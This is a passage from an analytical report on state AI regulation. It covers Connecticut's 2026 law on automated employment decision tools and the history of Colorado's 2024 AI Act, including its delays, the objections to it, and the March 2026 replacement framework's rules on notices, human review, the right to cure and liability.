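Another provision, in force since 1 October 2026, may do more about discrimination. An employer can't defend itself against a discrimination complaint by saying it used an automated tool. The human rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. This gives employers some incentive to test, though the law doesn't require it, and an employer that found a disparity and ignored it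 could end up worse off. The bill's original statement of purpose went further, proposing to make certain uses of these tools an unlawful discriminatory practice.

The law keeps impact assessments for the government's own purchases. A state agency that buys AI technology must assess it under state standards and publish the assessment at least 60 days before using the technology. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) shows that senators added the section on state agencies in their April amendment. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* notes that the employment rules do not require private companies to conduct risk assessments or set up internal governance, and that the law does not address "algorithmic discrimination".

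In his office's announcement, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), Lamont praised the bill, which he developed with Maroney and Attorney General William Tong, for balancing child protection, fair treatment of workers and innovation. Maroney said in the same announcement that it shields residents from potential bias in hiring. That description is generous, because the law's main requirement for employers is to give notice.

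The narrower scope won votes. CT Mirror (2026) reported that several House Republicans supported the bill and said many of their worries about small businesses had been addressed. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) says the association worked throughout the process to narrow or clarify provisions, but still warns employers of increased litigation risk. The law does not include the right to sue that the Consumer Federation of America had wanted, and expressly rules it out for the notice duties.

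The legislature may take up the subject again soon. The law sets up a working group to review other states' AI laws and propose legislation, and the group must report by 1 February 2027.

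## Colorado's 2024 AI Act and the two years of delay

Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 failed one day before Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, had wanted the two states to act together. After Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, Rodriguez had to choose between dropping his bill and going ahead alone. He went ahead, although Governor Polis's administration was among those asking him to set up a task force instead, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The House passed the bill 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7.

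### Which systems the Act covered

The Colorado General Assembly listed eight areas in which a decision could be consequential: education, employment, financial and lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The decision also had to have a legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident got the job, loan or service, or on its cost or terms. Colorado's act clearly covered tenant-screening tools, which the EU Act might not cover. The legal services category could have covered software that helps a legal aid office decide which applicants get a free lawyer.

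If a system did not make the decision by itself, coverage depended on whether its output was a "substantial factor". As in Connecticut's bill, this meant a factor that assists in making the decision and "is capable of altering the outcome", so the output did not have to change any particular decision. If a recruiter read every résumé and used the software's score only to break ties, the tool would still have been high-risk, because the score could alter who got an interview. The definition also included any prediction or recommendation about a person that someone used as "a basis" for the decision, even if it wasn't the main basis.

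Rodriguez's original bill shared four exceptions with the EU Act. The final text kept only two of them, for narrow procedural tasks and for detecting departures from past decisions. It dropped the exception for preparatory tasks, which the vendor of a ranking tool would most likely have tried to use.

The Act also had a longer list of exclusions for technologies such as spreadsheets, calculators, spell-checkers, spam filters, video games, anti-fraud tools without facial recognition, and chatbots whose terms of use prohibit discriminatory or harmful content. But it excluded these only if they did not make a consequential decision or serve as a substantial factor in one, and a system that did neither was not high-risk anyway. The list therefore seems to have had almost no legal effect, though it may have reassured companies.

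The exemptions for whole industries mattered more. Insurers subject to a separate section of Colorado's insurance law counted as fully compliant. So did banks, if regulators examined them under AI rules that were at least as strict as the Act and required regular audits for discrimination. The Act exempted systems approved by federal agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration. It also exempted systems that the federal government bought, except high-risk ones for decisions about employment or housing. Any company that relied on one of these exemptions had to prove it qualified.

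### What developers owed

Under the 2024 act, the vendor of a tool for ranking job applicants had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but only risks from the tool's "intended and contracted uses". If an employer licensed the tool for hiring and then used it to choose whom to lay off, the vendor was probably not responsible for the result.

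Most of the vendor's other duties were to disclose information. It had to tell the employer what types of data it had used to train the tool, how it had tested the tool for performance and discrimination, what the tool's known limits and harmful uses were, and how a person should monitor it. The employer needed these details to write its own impact assessment. The vendor also had to publish a statement that listed the types of high-risk systems it sold and summarized how it managed the risk of discrimination. It could leave trade secrets out of these disclosures.

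If the vendor's testing showed that the tool had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have caused it, the vendor had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every employer it knew to be using the tool. A credible report from an employer triggered the same duty. The duty gave vendors a reason to limit testing, because a vendor that never tested its tool would have had less to report. But a vendor that skipped testing would have struggled to show that it had used reasonable care.

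### What deployers owed

The employer had more to do than the vendor. A conditional exemption removed some of its duties if it was small:

| Deployer's duty | Timing | Small deployers exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Throughout use | No |
| Risk management program | Throughout use | Yes |
| Impact assessment | On deployment, then at least yearly and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Yes |
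| Review for algorithmic discrimination | By 1 February 2026, then at least yearly | Yes |
| Public statement about high-risk systems | Periodic updates | Yes |
| Notice to the person | Before the decision | No |
| Reasons, correction and appeal | After an adverse decision | No |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | No |

The impact assessment had to describe the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the metrics used to judge it, and plans for monitoring it. It had to analyze any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination and list the steps taken against it. The act sets no explicit deadline for the first assessment, but Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025) treats it as due before deployment. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an assessment written for another law counted if it was reasonably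 similar. The employer did not have to publish the assessment or get it approved, but the attorney general could demand to see it.

The Act separately required a yearly review, which was perhaps more useful than the impact assessment. An assessment could deal mostly with what might go wrong, but the review had to establish that the system "is not causing algorithmic discrimination". An employer could probably not do that without looking at whom the tool had rejected, though the Act did not prescribe a statistical test or a threshold.

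Before deciding on an applicant, the employer had to tell her that it was using the system, what the system was for, and how to contact the employer. The notice also had to mention any right she had under Colorado's privacy law to opt out of profiling. If the employer turned her down, it had to give her the main reasons, including how and how much the system had contributed and the type and source of the data the system had processed. She could correct wrong data and appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible. The employer could refuse an appeal only when appealing was not in her interest, for instance because delay might endanger her life.

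The small-deployer exemption applied only to organizations with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees. They also had to use the system as its developer intended, avoid training it on their own data, and pass on any comparable impact assessment the developer had provided. A property manager with 30 employees and an off-the-shelf screening tool could have qualified, but it would have lost the exemption if it tuned the tool on its own tenants' payment records. Developers had no exemption based on size.

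Companies also had to tell consumers when they were interacting with any AI system, high-risk or not, unless it was obvious.

### The legal protections and the penalties

As in Connecticut's bill, a company that carried out its specific duties and followed any rules the attorney general wrote got a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The presumption applied only in cases brought by the attorney general.

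The Act required a deployer's risk management program to be reasonable in light of NIST's AI risk management framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent. It also gave a defense to companies that found and fixed their own violations through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. To use that defense, a company had to otherwise comply with both the NIST framework and the ISO standard, or with another recognized framework that was at least as strict. Companies had no general right to cure violations after a notice from the attorney general.

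The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that each violation of the Act counted as a deceptive trade practice and carried a fine of up to $20,000. If a court treated each applicant as a separate violation, an employer that failed to notify 500 people could have faced fines of up to $10 million. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act.

The definition of algorithmic discrimination also excluded the use of a high-risk system for the sole purpose of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer could therefore use software to find more women to invite to apply for engineering jobs, but the exception did not cover choosing among the people in the pool. It also did not change what other discrimination laws prohibit. A similar exception protected companies that used a system only to test themselves for bias.

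### A promise to rewrite the law

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked Polis to veto the bill, arguing that it could keep small businesses from using AI tools. He signed it on 17 May 2024, but in his letter to legislators he called it a "complex compliance regime" and warned that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation and competition. He wanted Congress to act instead. A week later, trade groups told him in a joint letter (AFSA, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns*, 2024) that the bill's sponsors had not addressed most of the groups' concerns.

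On 13 June, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) published an open letter promising to revise the Act, which Phil Weiser would have enforced as attorney general. They planned to narrow the definition of AI systems, focus on developers instead of smaller companies that use AI inside software they buy, and replace "a proactive disclosure regime" with investigations after the fact. They also said they would clarify that a consumer's right of appeal meant an appeal to the attorney general, but the Act gave consumers an appeal to the deployer, which this change would have taken away.

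Less than a month after the Act was signed, its chief sponsor had agreed to give up much of what made it risk-based. The Trump administration's pressure on state AI laws can't explain this first retreat, because Trump did not return to the presidency until January 2025.

### The task force and the failed bill of 2025

A legislative task force chaired by Rodriguez, with Representative Brianna Titone as vice chair, met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Its members included business lobbyists, a union representative, consumer advocates and law professors. Mark Champoux, representing the Colorado Technology Association and its partners, opened his slides with the June letter. In *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), he asked for narrower definitions, a right to cure, and an end to mandatory self-reporting. He also wanted to replace consumers' appeals with a chance to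 report concerns to the attorney general.

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) found apparent consensus on only a few relatively minor changes. Members thought more talks could produce agreement on some other matters, such as the list of consequential decisions and the timing of impact assessments. But they firmly disagreed about the definition of "substantial factor", the duty of care, the small-business exemption, the right to cure, trade secrets and appeals. The task force made no substantive recommendation on these issues.

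Rodriguez and Titone introduced Senate Bill 25-318 on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. It would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. According to Legislative Council Staff's summary, the bill would also have defined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing discrimination laws, delayed most duties to January 2027, and repealed the deployer's duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. Companies would no longer have had to repeat an impact assessment within 90 days of a modification.

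Some of the bill's other provisions were stricter. It would have required impact assessments to cover risks to accessibility, labor rights and privacy as well as discrimination. It would also have limited the defense for violations that companies corrected on their own to those that were inadvertent, did not result from negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 customers.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025), the official record of the committee hearing on 5 May, lists no witness in support of the bill. The Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it, three other industry groups wanted amendments, and the state's labor federation, the Colorado AFL-CIO, was neutral. The committee then voted 5 to 2 to shelve the bill, on Rodriguez's own motion.

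Kjersten Forseth, the AFL-CIO's lobbyist, blamed the failure on divisions within industry. "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted," she told the committee, as quoted in The Colorado Sun's *Attempt to tweak Colorado's first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025). Her point about divisions has independent support, though the 90% figure does not. David Stauss, quoted in IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, said the amendment failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who should be responsible for a model after its release.

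Later that day, Polis, Weiser and four other Democratic officeholders asked legislators to delay the Act until January 2027. The session ended two days later with the February 2026 date still in place.

### The special session and the fight over liability

Polis called a special session for August 2025, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million, and put the AI law on its agenda. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes this as an attempt to force a resolution before February. Rodriguez had wanted to negotiate over the summer and pass a bill in the 2026 regular session.

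He nevertheless introduced Senate Bill 25B-004, a thirteen-page replacement for the Act. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* describes it as an effort to keep the consumer protections while simplifying the requirements. By then, according to Stauss, civil society groups were probably willing to give up the right of appeal, accept a weaker duty of care and drop the reports to the attorney general. The dispute was now over who would pay when a system discriminated.

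On Sunday, 24 August, senior Democrats told colleagues that they had the outline of a deal. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that Rodriguez introduced an amendment late that day to make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable. A successful claimant could then collect the full amount from either company, and the two companies would have to divide the cost between them. The amendment would also have removed a safe harbor from the original bill.

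If a hiring tool turns away older applicants, the cause might be the vendor's training data or the employer's settings, and outsiders would struggle to find out which. Joint liability would have let a claim succeed without settling that question, but a careful vendor could have ended up paying for an employer's misuse of its product. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) notes that developers do not deal directly with the consumers involved.

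By Monday morning the deal was failing. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together, and that "big tech" had rejected the liability. That account omits the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which represents far more than technology companies and called the provision harmful. Organizations of school boards and school executives also welcomed a delay, according to The Sum & Substance, because they could not afford to comply with the existing law by February.

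Rodriguez cut his bill down to a change of date. Squire Patton Boggs' *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025) reports that the House first voted for 1 October 2026 but then accepted the Senate's date of 30 June. The final House vote was 48 to 14, and all but two of those voting no were Democrats, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Titone took her name off the bill in protest and urged colleagues to reject it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) replaced 1 February with 30 June 2026 and left the duties as they had been since 2024. Polis signed it on 28 August.

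### How well the objections hold up

The complaints that produced the delay were more practical than the constitutional challenge that reached federal court in April 2026. In a letter quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), the Colorado Technology Association called many of the requirements "vague and very broad" and argued that the definition of AI could describe all software. The breadth of that definition mattered less than the association suggested, because nearly all of the act's duties depended on a consequential decision, and a program could count as AI without carrying them. The term "substantial factor" was also broad, and it was more important.

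The complaint about vagueness is stronger for the duty of care. The Act did not define reasonable care or state how large a disparity between groups a company could tolerate. Because it covered only "unlawful" disparities, a company also had to work out what other statutes prohibit. The presumption was supposed to give companies a reliable way to comply, but it was circular because a company earned it by complying with "this section", and the section's first requirement was reasonable care. A court would probably have read "this section" to mean the more specific duties. The attorney general could have filled many of these gaps with rules, but in May 2025, nine months before the original start date, The Colorado Sun reported that the detailed rules had yet to be written.

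Vagueness can't have been the whole problem, because the technology association opposed SB 25-318 even though it would have deleted the duty of care and tied discrimination to a list of existing laws. The association's president, Brittany Morris Saunders, asked for more time, citing the state's competitiveness and the difficulty of implementation.

The cost argument is harder to judge, since the Act never applied. In their June letter, Polis and his co-signers relayed businesses' fears of prohibitive costs, job losses and trouble raising capital, but gave no figures. According to Legislative Council Staff, the state budget had given Colorado's judicial department about $54,000 a year and half a staff position, before benefits and equipment, because the Act covered computer systems in its probation service. That seems manageable for a state agency, but it is weak evidence of what the Act would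 have cost a hospital with dozens of systems or a startup with five employees.

Startups had some reason to worry about the law. A five-person company that sold a hiring tool would have had the same developer duties as Workday, while a small employer that bought the tool could have avoided much of the paperwork. The law would therefore have burdened mostly the small businesses that built software, rather than those that used ordinary software.

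The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also warned of litigation costs, but the Act created no private right to sue.

The technology association read the Act's appeal provision correctly. It argued that people could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse", since they would not know whether discrimination had affected it. The Act did not require an appellant to allege an error, and it set no deadline. An employer that used a ranking tool to fill ten jobs from 5,000 applicants might have had to give 4,990 people a human review if they asked, though no one knows how many would have. The Act also did not specify how thorough the review had to be, so an employer under pressure could have made it very quick. Requiring appellants to give grounds and meet a deadline would have solved much of this problem without removing the appeal.

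### The replies from the Act's supporters

Rodriguez argued that he had already compromised. In 2024 he told the Senate that his bill had originally covered many more technologies. At the hearing in May 2025 he said its main purpose was trust and transparency, and complained of resistance from "an industry that's never been regulated". In August he asked senators whether a company whose system determines who gets hired, what tenants pay and who receives medical care should "ever be held to account".

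Consumer advocates thought from the beginning that the Act was too weak. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told Pluribus News that it was a step in the right direction but would need aggressive enforcement. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Colorado Sun that its enforcement provisions were very weak, its small-business exemption far too broad, and its trade secret exemption open to abuse. He still considered it as good as he could hope for, given that it "has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech company". Workday, which makes HR software, said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. It congratulated Polis on the bill's passage, so the technology industry was not united against the Act.

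Forseth argued that workers were already subject to AI without knowing when or how companies used it. This is a good answer to the requests for more time, because each delay left applicants without notices and explanations, even though those duties were simpler than the risk programs and impact assessments. Legislators could have let the notices begin in February 2026 and postponed the rest. SB 25-318 moved toward this by setting an earlier date for consumer notices than for most other duties, but the August 2025 bill delayed everything together.

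### Did the Act drive employers away?

Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber told The Sum & Substance in August 2025 that he had talked with businesses that were pausing expansions, considering moves out of state or rethinking plans to come to Colorado. His account is some evidence that the Act affected decisions, but it comes secondhand from a business group, without company names or numbers.

The best-known example is Palantir, a data-analytics company and Colorado's largest publicly traded business, which announced on 17 February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area. Rutledge (2026) blames the AI law for the move in *Colorado Regulatory Climate Draws Scrutiny After Palantir Relocates Headquarters to Florida*, a commentary published by Complete Colorado (2026). She quotes a passage about the law from Palantir's annual report and stresses that the company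 had compared the law with the EU's. But in the passage she quotes, Palantir describes the law without giving it as the reason for the move.

Palantir gave no reason for the move in its announcement and did not answer the Miami Herald's questions about its motive. In the same annual report, it warned investors about activists' protests at its properties. It had also faced sustained protests before it left Palo Alto in 2020, according to the Herald's *Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Here are 5 takeaways*. In both cities, demonstrators objected to its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

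It is also unclear how much of Palantir moved. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Polis estimated as many as 600 people worked directly or indirectly for the company in Colorado, but he did not know whether the announcement would affect their jobs. The new headquarters was initially at a co-working space, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026).

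The AI law may have been one of several considerations for Palantir, but moving its headquarters would have been a poor way to avoid the law. The Act applied to any developer or deployer doing business in Colorado, wherever its headquarters was, and Polis had already convened a group to replace it. The Act also exempted most AI systems that the federal government buys, and federal contracts brought in $1.9 billion of Palantir's $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025.

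## The working group's March 2026 framework

Polis's working group first met on 16 October 2025, seven weeks after he signed the delay. In the letter creating it, quoted in The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025), he asked for evidence-based policies that would reduce bias, avoid ambiguity and leave room for innovation. He also wrote that "Colorado should not go it alone" and told members to study other states' laws, including California's.

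### Who negotiated the draft

The legislature's 2024 task force had 26 members, including lobbyists and four lawmakers. Polis's group had no lawmakers or lobbyists, though the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado Technology Association had seats. The Gazette counted 19 voting members, and The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025) counted 18. The members came from companies that develop AI, organizations that use it, and labor and advocacy groups. Only five people served on both panels, including Loren Furman, the president of the Colorado Chamber, which had proposed a similar format in August.

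Representative Titone told StateScoop, in *Colorado releases new AI policy framework*, that the group deliberately excluded legislators because of open meeting laws. Meeting privately probably made it easier for trade groups and unions to compromise. It also means the public can't see what each group received in return for its concessions.

Adam Burrows, a venture capitalist at Range Ventures, and Sam Gilman of the advocacy group Community Economic Defense Project acted as go-betweens for the business and consumer groups, according to The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026). Burrows said the members disagreed most about liability and enforcement and spent hundreds of hours on them.

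The group put off its final vote several times. Coltrain and Klamann report in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that one late dispute was whether to exempt hospitals and insurers altogether. Talks on other points ran into the night of Monday, 16 March, and Furman suggested another delay. Polis announced a "unanimous agreement" the next day.

Every member voted to adopt the framework, but nearly all of them also voted for "targeted revisions". Members could have wanted different revisions, and some might have found others' changes unacceptable. Burrows said he was one of the few who voted for the text as it stood. The vote therefore showed that all the members preferred this draft, in most cases with changes, to the 2024 Act, which was due to start on 30 June. If the talks failed, businesses faced that law in full. Consumer advocates had already seen legislators postpone it once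 and had reason to expect that they would try to postpone it again.

The draft bill, Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), is 13 pages long and is labeled "Version: KILO". Kilo stands for K in the radio alphabet, so if the group lettered its drafts in order, this was the eleventh. One published copy is titled "Final with Revisions" and may include small edits made after the vote, but its main points match law firms' summaries from later in March.

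### Which tools and decisions it covered

The definition of automated decision-making technology did not require machine learning. A tenant-screening program that adds points for income and subtracts them for past evictions could qualify, since it processes personal information and computes a score that helps a landlord decide. Covington's *Colorado Officials Push to Repeal and Replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) calls the draft's definitions arguably broader than the 2024 Act's but notes that new exceptions narrowed them.

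One exception covered basic software, such as firewalls, spell-checkers, calculators and spreadsheets that a human analyzes without machine learning. Another covered tools that only summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The third covered chatbots and similar products, but only if nobody contracted, marketed, configured or intended them for consequential decisions and if an acceptable use policy prohibited that use.

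The 2024 Act also excluded spell-checkers and some chatbots, but only when they did not affect a consequential decision, so its exclusions had almost no effect. Covington points out that the March 2026 draft's exclusions could apply even when someone used the tool for such a decision. If a recruiter pasted fifty résumés into a general chatbot and asked for the best five, although the chatbot's terms forbade it, the employer could argue that the chatbot was not covered. The applicants would then get no notice because the recruiter had violated the chatbot's terms. The attorney general could reply that the recruiter intended the chatbot for hiring, and the draft did not specify whose intention counted.

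Axios' *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026) reported that the draft excluded "large language models like ChatGPT". That was true of most everyday uses, but the draft would still have covered a vendor that built a hiring product on such a model.

The exception for summaries also left a gap. A program that reduces a three-page résumé to four lines can leave out the relevant job and keep the applicant from getting an interview, even though it produces no score or recommendation.

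The framework covered seven of the 2024 Act's eight areas: education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. As Mayer Brown noted, it dropped legal services, so it did not cover software that helps a legal aid office choose its clients. It also defined some areas more specifically. Housing meant the lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado, insurance included pricing and claims handling, and government services included decisions on renewing benefits. The framework covered a higher price only if it was reasonably likely to materially limit a person's access, so a landlord could have charged one tenant slightly more than another without triggering the rules.

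The draft also listed activities that did not count as consequential decisions, including advertising, search, routine scheduling, customer service triage and fraud prevention. The fraud exclusion could have greatly affected public benefits. An agency that stopped payment after its software flagged a claim as suspicious could have described this as fraud prevention, even though the claimant had lost her income.

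Hospitals and insurers won most of what they wanted in the late dispute. Insurers subject to a separate section of Colorado's insurance law, which the 2024 Act had also recognized, counted as compliant for their insurance business. Health care organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, were exempt except as employers. They had to notify patients only in general terms that they used "advanced technologies", and could do so within a longer document about patients' rights. They had to disclose more when software determined whether a patient qualified for financial assistance.

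Law firms described the health care exemption differently. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* says the draft expanded the exemption to most of the covered organizations' AI activities, while Covington says the draft limited it to organizations that gave notice. Both descriptions fit the text, because the draft exempted more activities but required notice. Under the framework, a patient whose hospital refused a treatment based on a program's output would not have received an individual explanation. Two of the seven areas were therefore much less protected than the list suggests.

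### The "materially influence" test

The draft covered a tool in one of the seven areas only if its output materially influenced the decision, meaning that the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. Its examples of such influence included constraining the options and ranking, scoring or recommending people. It excluded "incidental, trivial or clerical uses".

Under the 2024 Act, a "substantial factor" only had to assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. The change from "capable of altering" to "affects" is the main difference between the two tests. Mayer Brown concluded that the new test set a higher bar. For a hiring tool, the tests would probably have worked like this:

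| How the recruiter uses the tool | 2024 Act | March framework |
|---|---|---|
| Opens only the top 20 applications in its ranking | Covered | Covered |
| Reads every application and uses the score to break ties | Covered | Covered when the score breaks a tie |
| Considers the score but would have chosen the same people without it | Covered | Arguable |
| Uses it only to book interviews | Not covered | Not covered |

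The third case is arguable because the draft's two conditions support different answers. If the recruiter would have made the same choices anyway, the score did not affect the outcome in the ordinary sense. But the draft also counted scoring and "otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made" as affecting the outcome, so a regulator could have argued that a recruiter who considers a score for every applicant is making the decision differently.

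The stricter reading would have been hard to apply. The employer had to give its first notice before deciding on any applicant, when it could not yet know whether the score would change the result. A cautious employer would have notified everyone, but another could have told its recruiters to treat scores as advisory and then claimed that the tool changed nothing. A rejected applicant would have had no way to check that claim.

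The group left much of this to the attorney general, who could write rules with examples, objective indicators and presumptions. According to Seyfarth, the August 2026 draft rules still offered the public a choice of two standards for deciding whether a factor is more than trivial.

### What developers owed

The vendor of a hiring tool had to give each employer a general statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses. It also had to describe the tool's known limitations and risks and, as far as it knew them, the categories of training data. It had to explain how to monitor the tool and have a human review its results, and supply whatever the employer reasonably needed to write its notices to applicants. The vendor could withhold trade secrets if it told the employer it was doing so. These requirements applied only to tools marketed, configured, sold or licensed for consequential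 decisions.

The March framework left out the 2024 Act's requirement that vendors describe how they tested for performance and discrimination. It would have required them to disclose only known limitations, so a vendor that never checked whether its tool scored older applicants lower would have had nothing to disclose on the subject.

The duty to report updates was stricter. A vendor had to tell employers "within a reasonable time" about any change that it knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to materially affect the tool's results. This included changes to the model's parameters or default settings. Employers need these notices because a vendor can change an online product overnight, and an employer that tested the old version may not realize it is using a new one.

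The definition of a developer included companies that made components for these tools, unless another company built the component into a covered tool without the maker's actual knowledge. A programmer who wrote a free software library would therefore not have been responsible for every hiring product that used it. A company that built a tool only for its own use was not a developer either, though it still had a deployer's duties.

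### What the affected person received

Under the framework, an employer had to give applicants a "clear and conspicuous notice" that it used covered technology for consequential decisions, and tell them how to learn more. A prominent link near the application form was enough. The notice did not have to name the tool or explain what it was for, so an employer could have used the same notice for every job it advertised.

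If the employer then rejected an applicant, it had 30 calendar days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. It also had to tell her how to obtain and correct her personal data and how to request human review "if available". She had to make a separate request to find out the tool's name, who made it, or what kinds of data it had used and where they came from.

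The 2024 Act would have entitled a rejected job applicant to the main reasons for the decision, but the March framework did not mention reasons. An employer could perhaps have complied by writing that it had chosen other candidates and that a program had ranked the applications, which would give the applicant almost nothing to act on. However, the draft required the attorney general to clarify these disclosures by 31 December 2026, one day before the duties began, and the rules could have required more detail for particular fields.

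The group also tried to avoid duplicate paperwork. A bank that refused a loan could combine the framework's notice with the one it already had to send under federal credit law, as long as the combined notice included everything the framework required. Schools could use the notices, record requests and amendment procedures they already had under FERPA, the federal law on student records.

The applicant could correct wrong facts but not scores, predictions or opinions, and a correction did not oblige the employer to reconsider. If her file contained someone else's criminal record, she could have it removed, but to get another decision she had to ask for human review, which the employer was required to provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

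The draft set a high standard for that review, which an employee would not have met by just looking at the score and confirming it. The reviewer needed training and the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer also had to look at the available relevant evidence, understand the tool's limits and the main factors behind its output, and not default to the tool's answer.

The draft did not define "commercially reasonable". Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* observed that the wording did not seem to guarantee a review. The phrase responded to the complaint that the 2024 Act allowed unlimited appeals. According to The Sum & Substance, some companies and schools had warned that appeals would take up most of their staff. If each review took ten minutes, an employer with 4,990 rejected applicants could need more than 800 hours.

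The complaint was fair, but the solution went further than it had to. The group made review depend on cost and let the employer make the first judgment, so applicants could not be sure they had a right to review. The group could instead have set a deadline or required applicants to give grounds.

Developers and deployers had to keep compliance records for at least three years. For deployers, the three years ran from the date of the decision.

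### What the group removed

| Provision | 2024 Act | March framework |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management program | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Yearly review for algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Public statement about the systems in use or on sale | Yes | No |
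| Notice whenever a person interacts with AI | Yes, unless obvious | No |
| Notice before a consequential decision | Yes, with the system's purpose | Yes, but more general |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons | Description of the decision and the tool's role |
| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |

Marr (2026) writes in *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* that the framework erases the law's bias audit requirements. The 2024 Act did not require an outside audit, but its yearly review was similar to one. With the review and the assessment removed, no provision required anyone to compare how a tool treated different groups.

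The framework had no exemption for small deployers. There was little need for one, because the 2024 Act had exempted them mainly from the programs, assessments and reviews that the group dropped for everyone.

Axios reported that the draft "would still prohibit discrimination" in the areas it covered, but that prohibition came from other laws, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, which would have applied without the framework. The draft added that neither using automated technology nor complying with the framework was an excuse for breaking those laws.

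### Enforcement and the right to cure

Only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, by treating a violation as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. The draft created no new right for individuals to sue, but it preserved the rights they already had. For example, a rejected job applicant could still have brought a discrimination claim, but she could not have sued the employer for failing to send her a notice.

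Before going to court, the attorney general had to give the company written notice and 90 days to cure the violation. If the company cured the violation in time, the attorney general could not seek civil penalties for it, but could still ask a court for an order to prevent future violations.

Senator Rodriguez later compared this right to a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports. The draft partly met that objection, because the attorney general did not have to offer a cure period for knowing or repeated violations. Still, a company that ignored the law until someone complained could have escaped penalties the first time unless the attorney general could show that the violation was knowing. A late cure may also do little for the person affected. For example, a rental applicant who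 gets an explanation six months after being rejected has already lost the apartment. The legislature later shortened the cure period to 60 days.

### How the group settled the liability dispute

The August 2025 special-session talks failed over joint and several liability. The working group replaced it with liability divided by relative fault. The new rule applied to lawsuits under existing state discrimination laws, in which a court would decide how much each company had contributed to the violation.

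Suppose an older applicant wins $100,000 because a hiring tool lowered her score because of her age. The court finds the vendor 70 percent at fault for training the tool on biased records and the employer 30 percent at fault for ignoring signs of a problem. The vendor would owe her $70,000 and the employer $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she could have collected the whole $100,000 from the employer and left the employer to recover $70,000 from the vendor.

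The draft also limited a developer's liability to cases where the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for, and where the tool materially influenced the decision. If an employer bought a tool for assigning training courses and used it to choose whom to lay off, the employer alone would have been responsible.

Vendors could not use their contracts to avoid their share of liability. A large software company might require every customer to reimburse it for any discrimination damages, and a small employer would have little power to refuse. The draft made such a clause void to the extent that it covered damages from the vendor's own discriminatory acts. Likewise, an employer could not pass the cost of its own discrimination to the vendor. The one exception allowed a vendor to enforce a reimbursement clause if the employer had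 used the tool for an unintended purpose and the vendor had met its documentation duties. Vendors and employers could still buy insurance.

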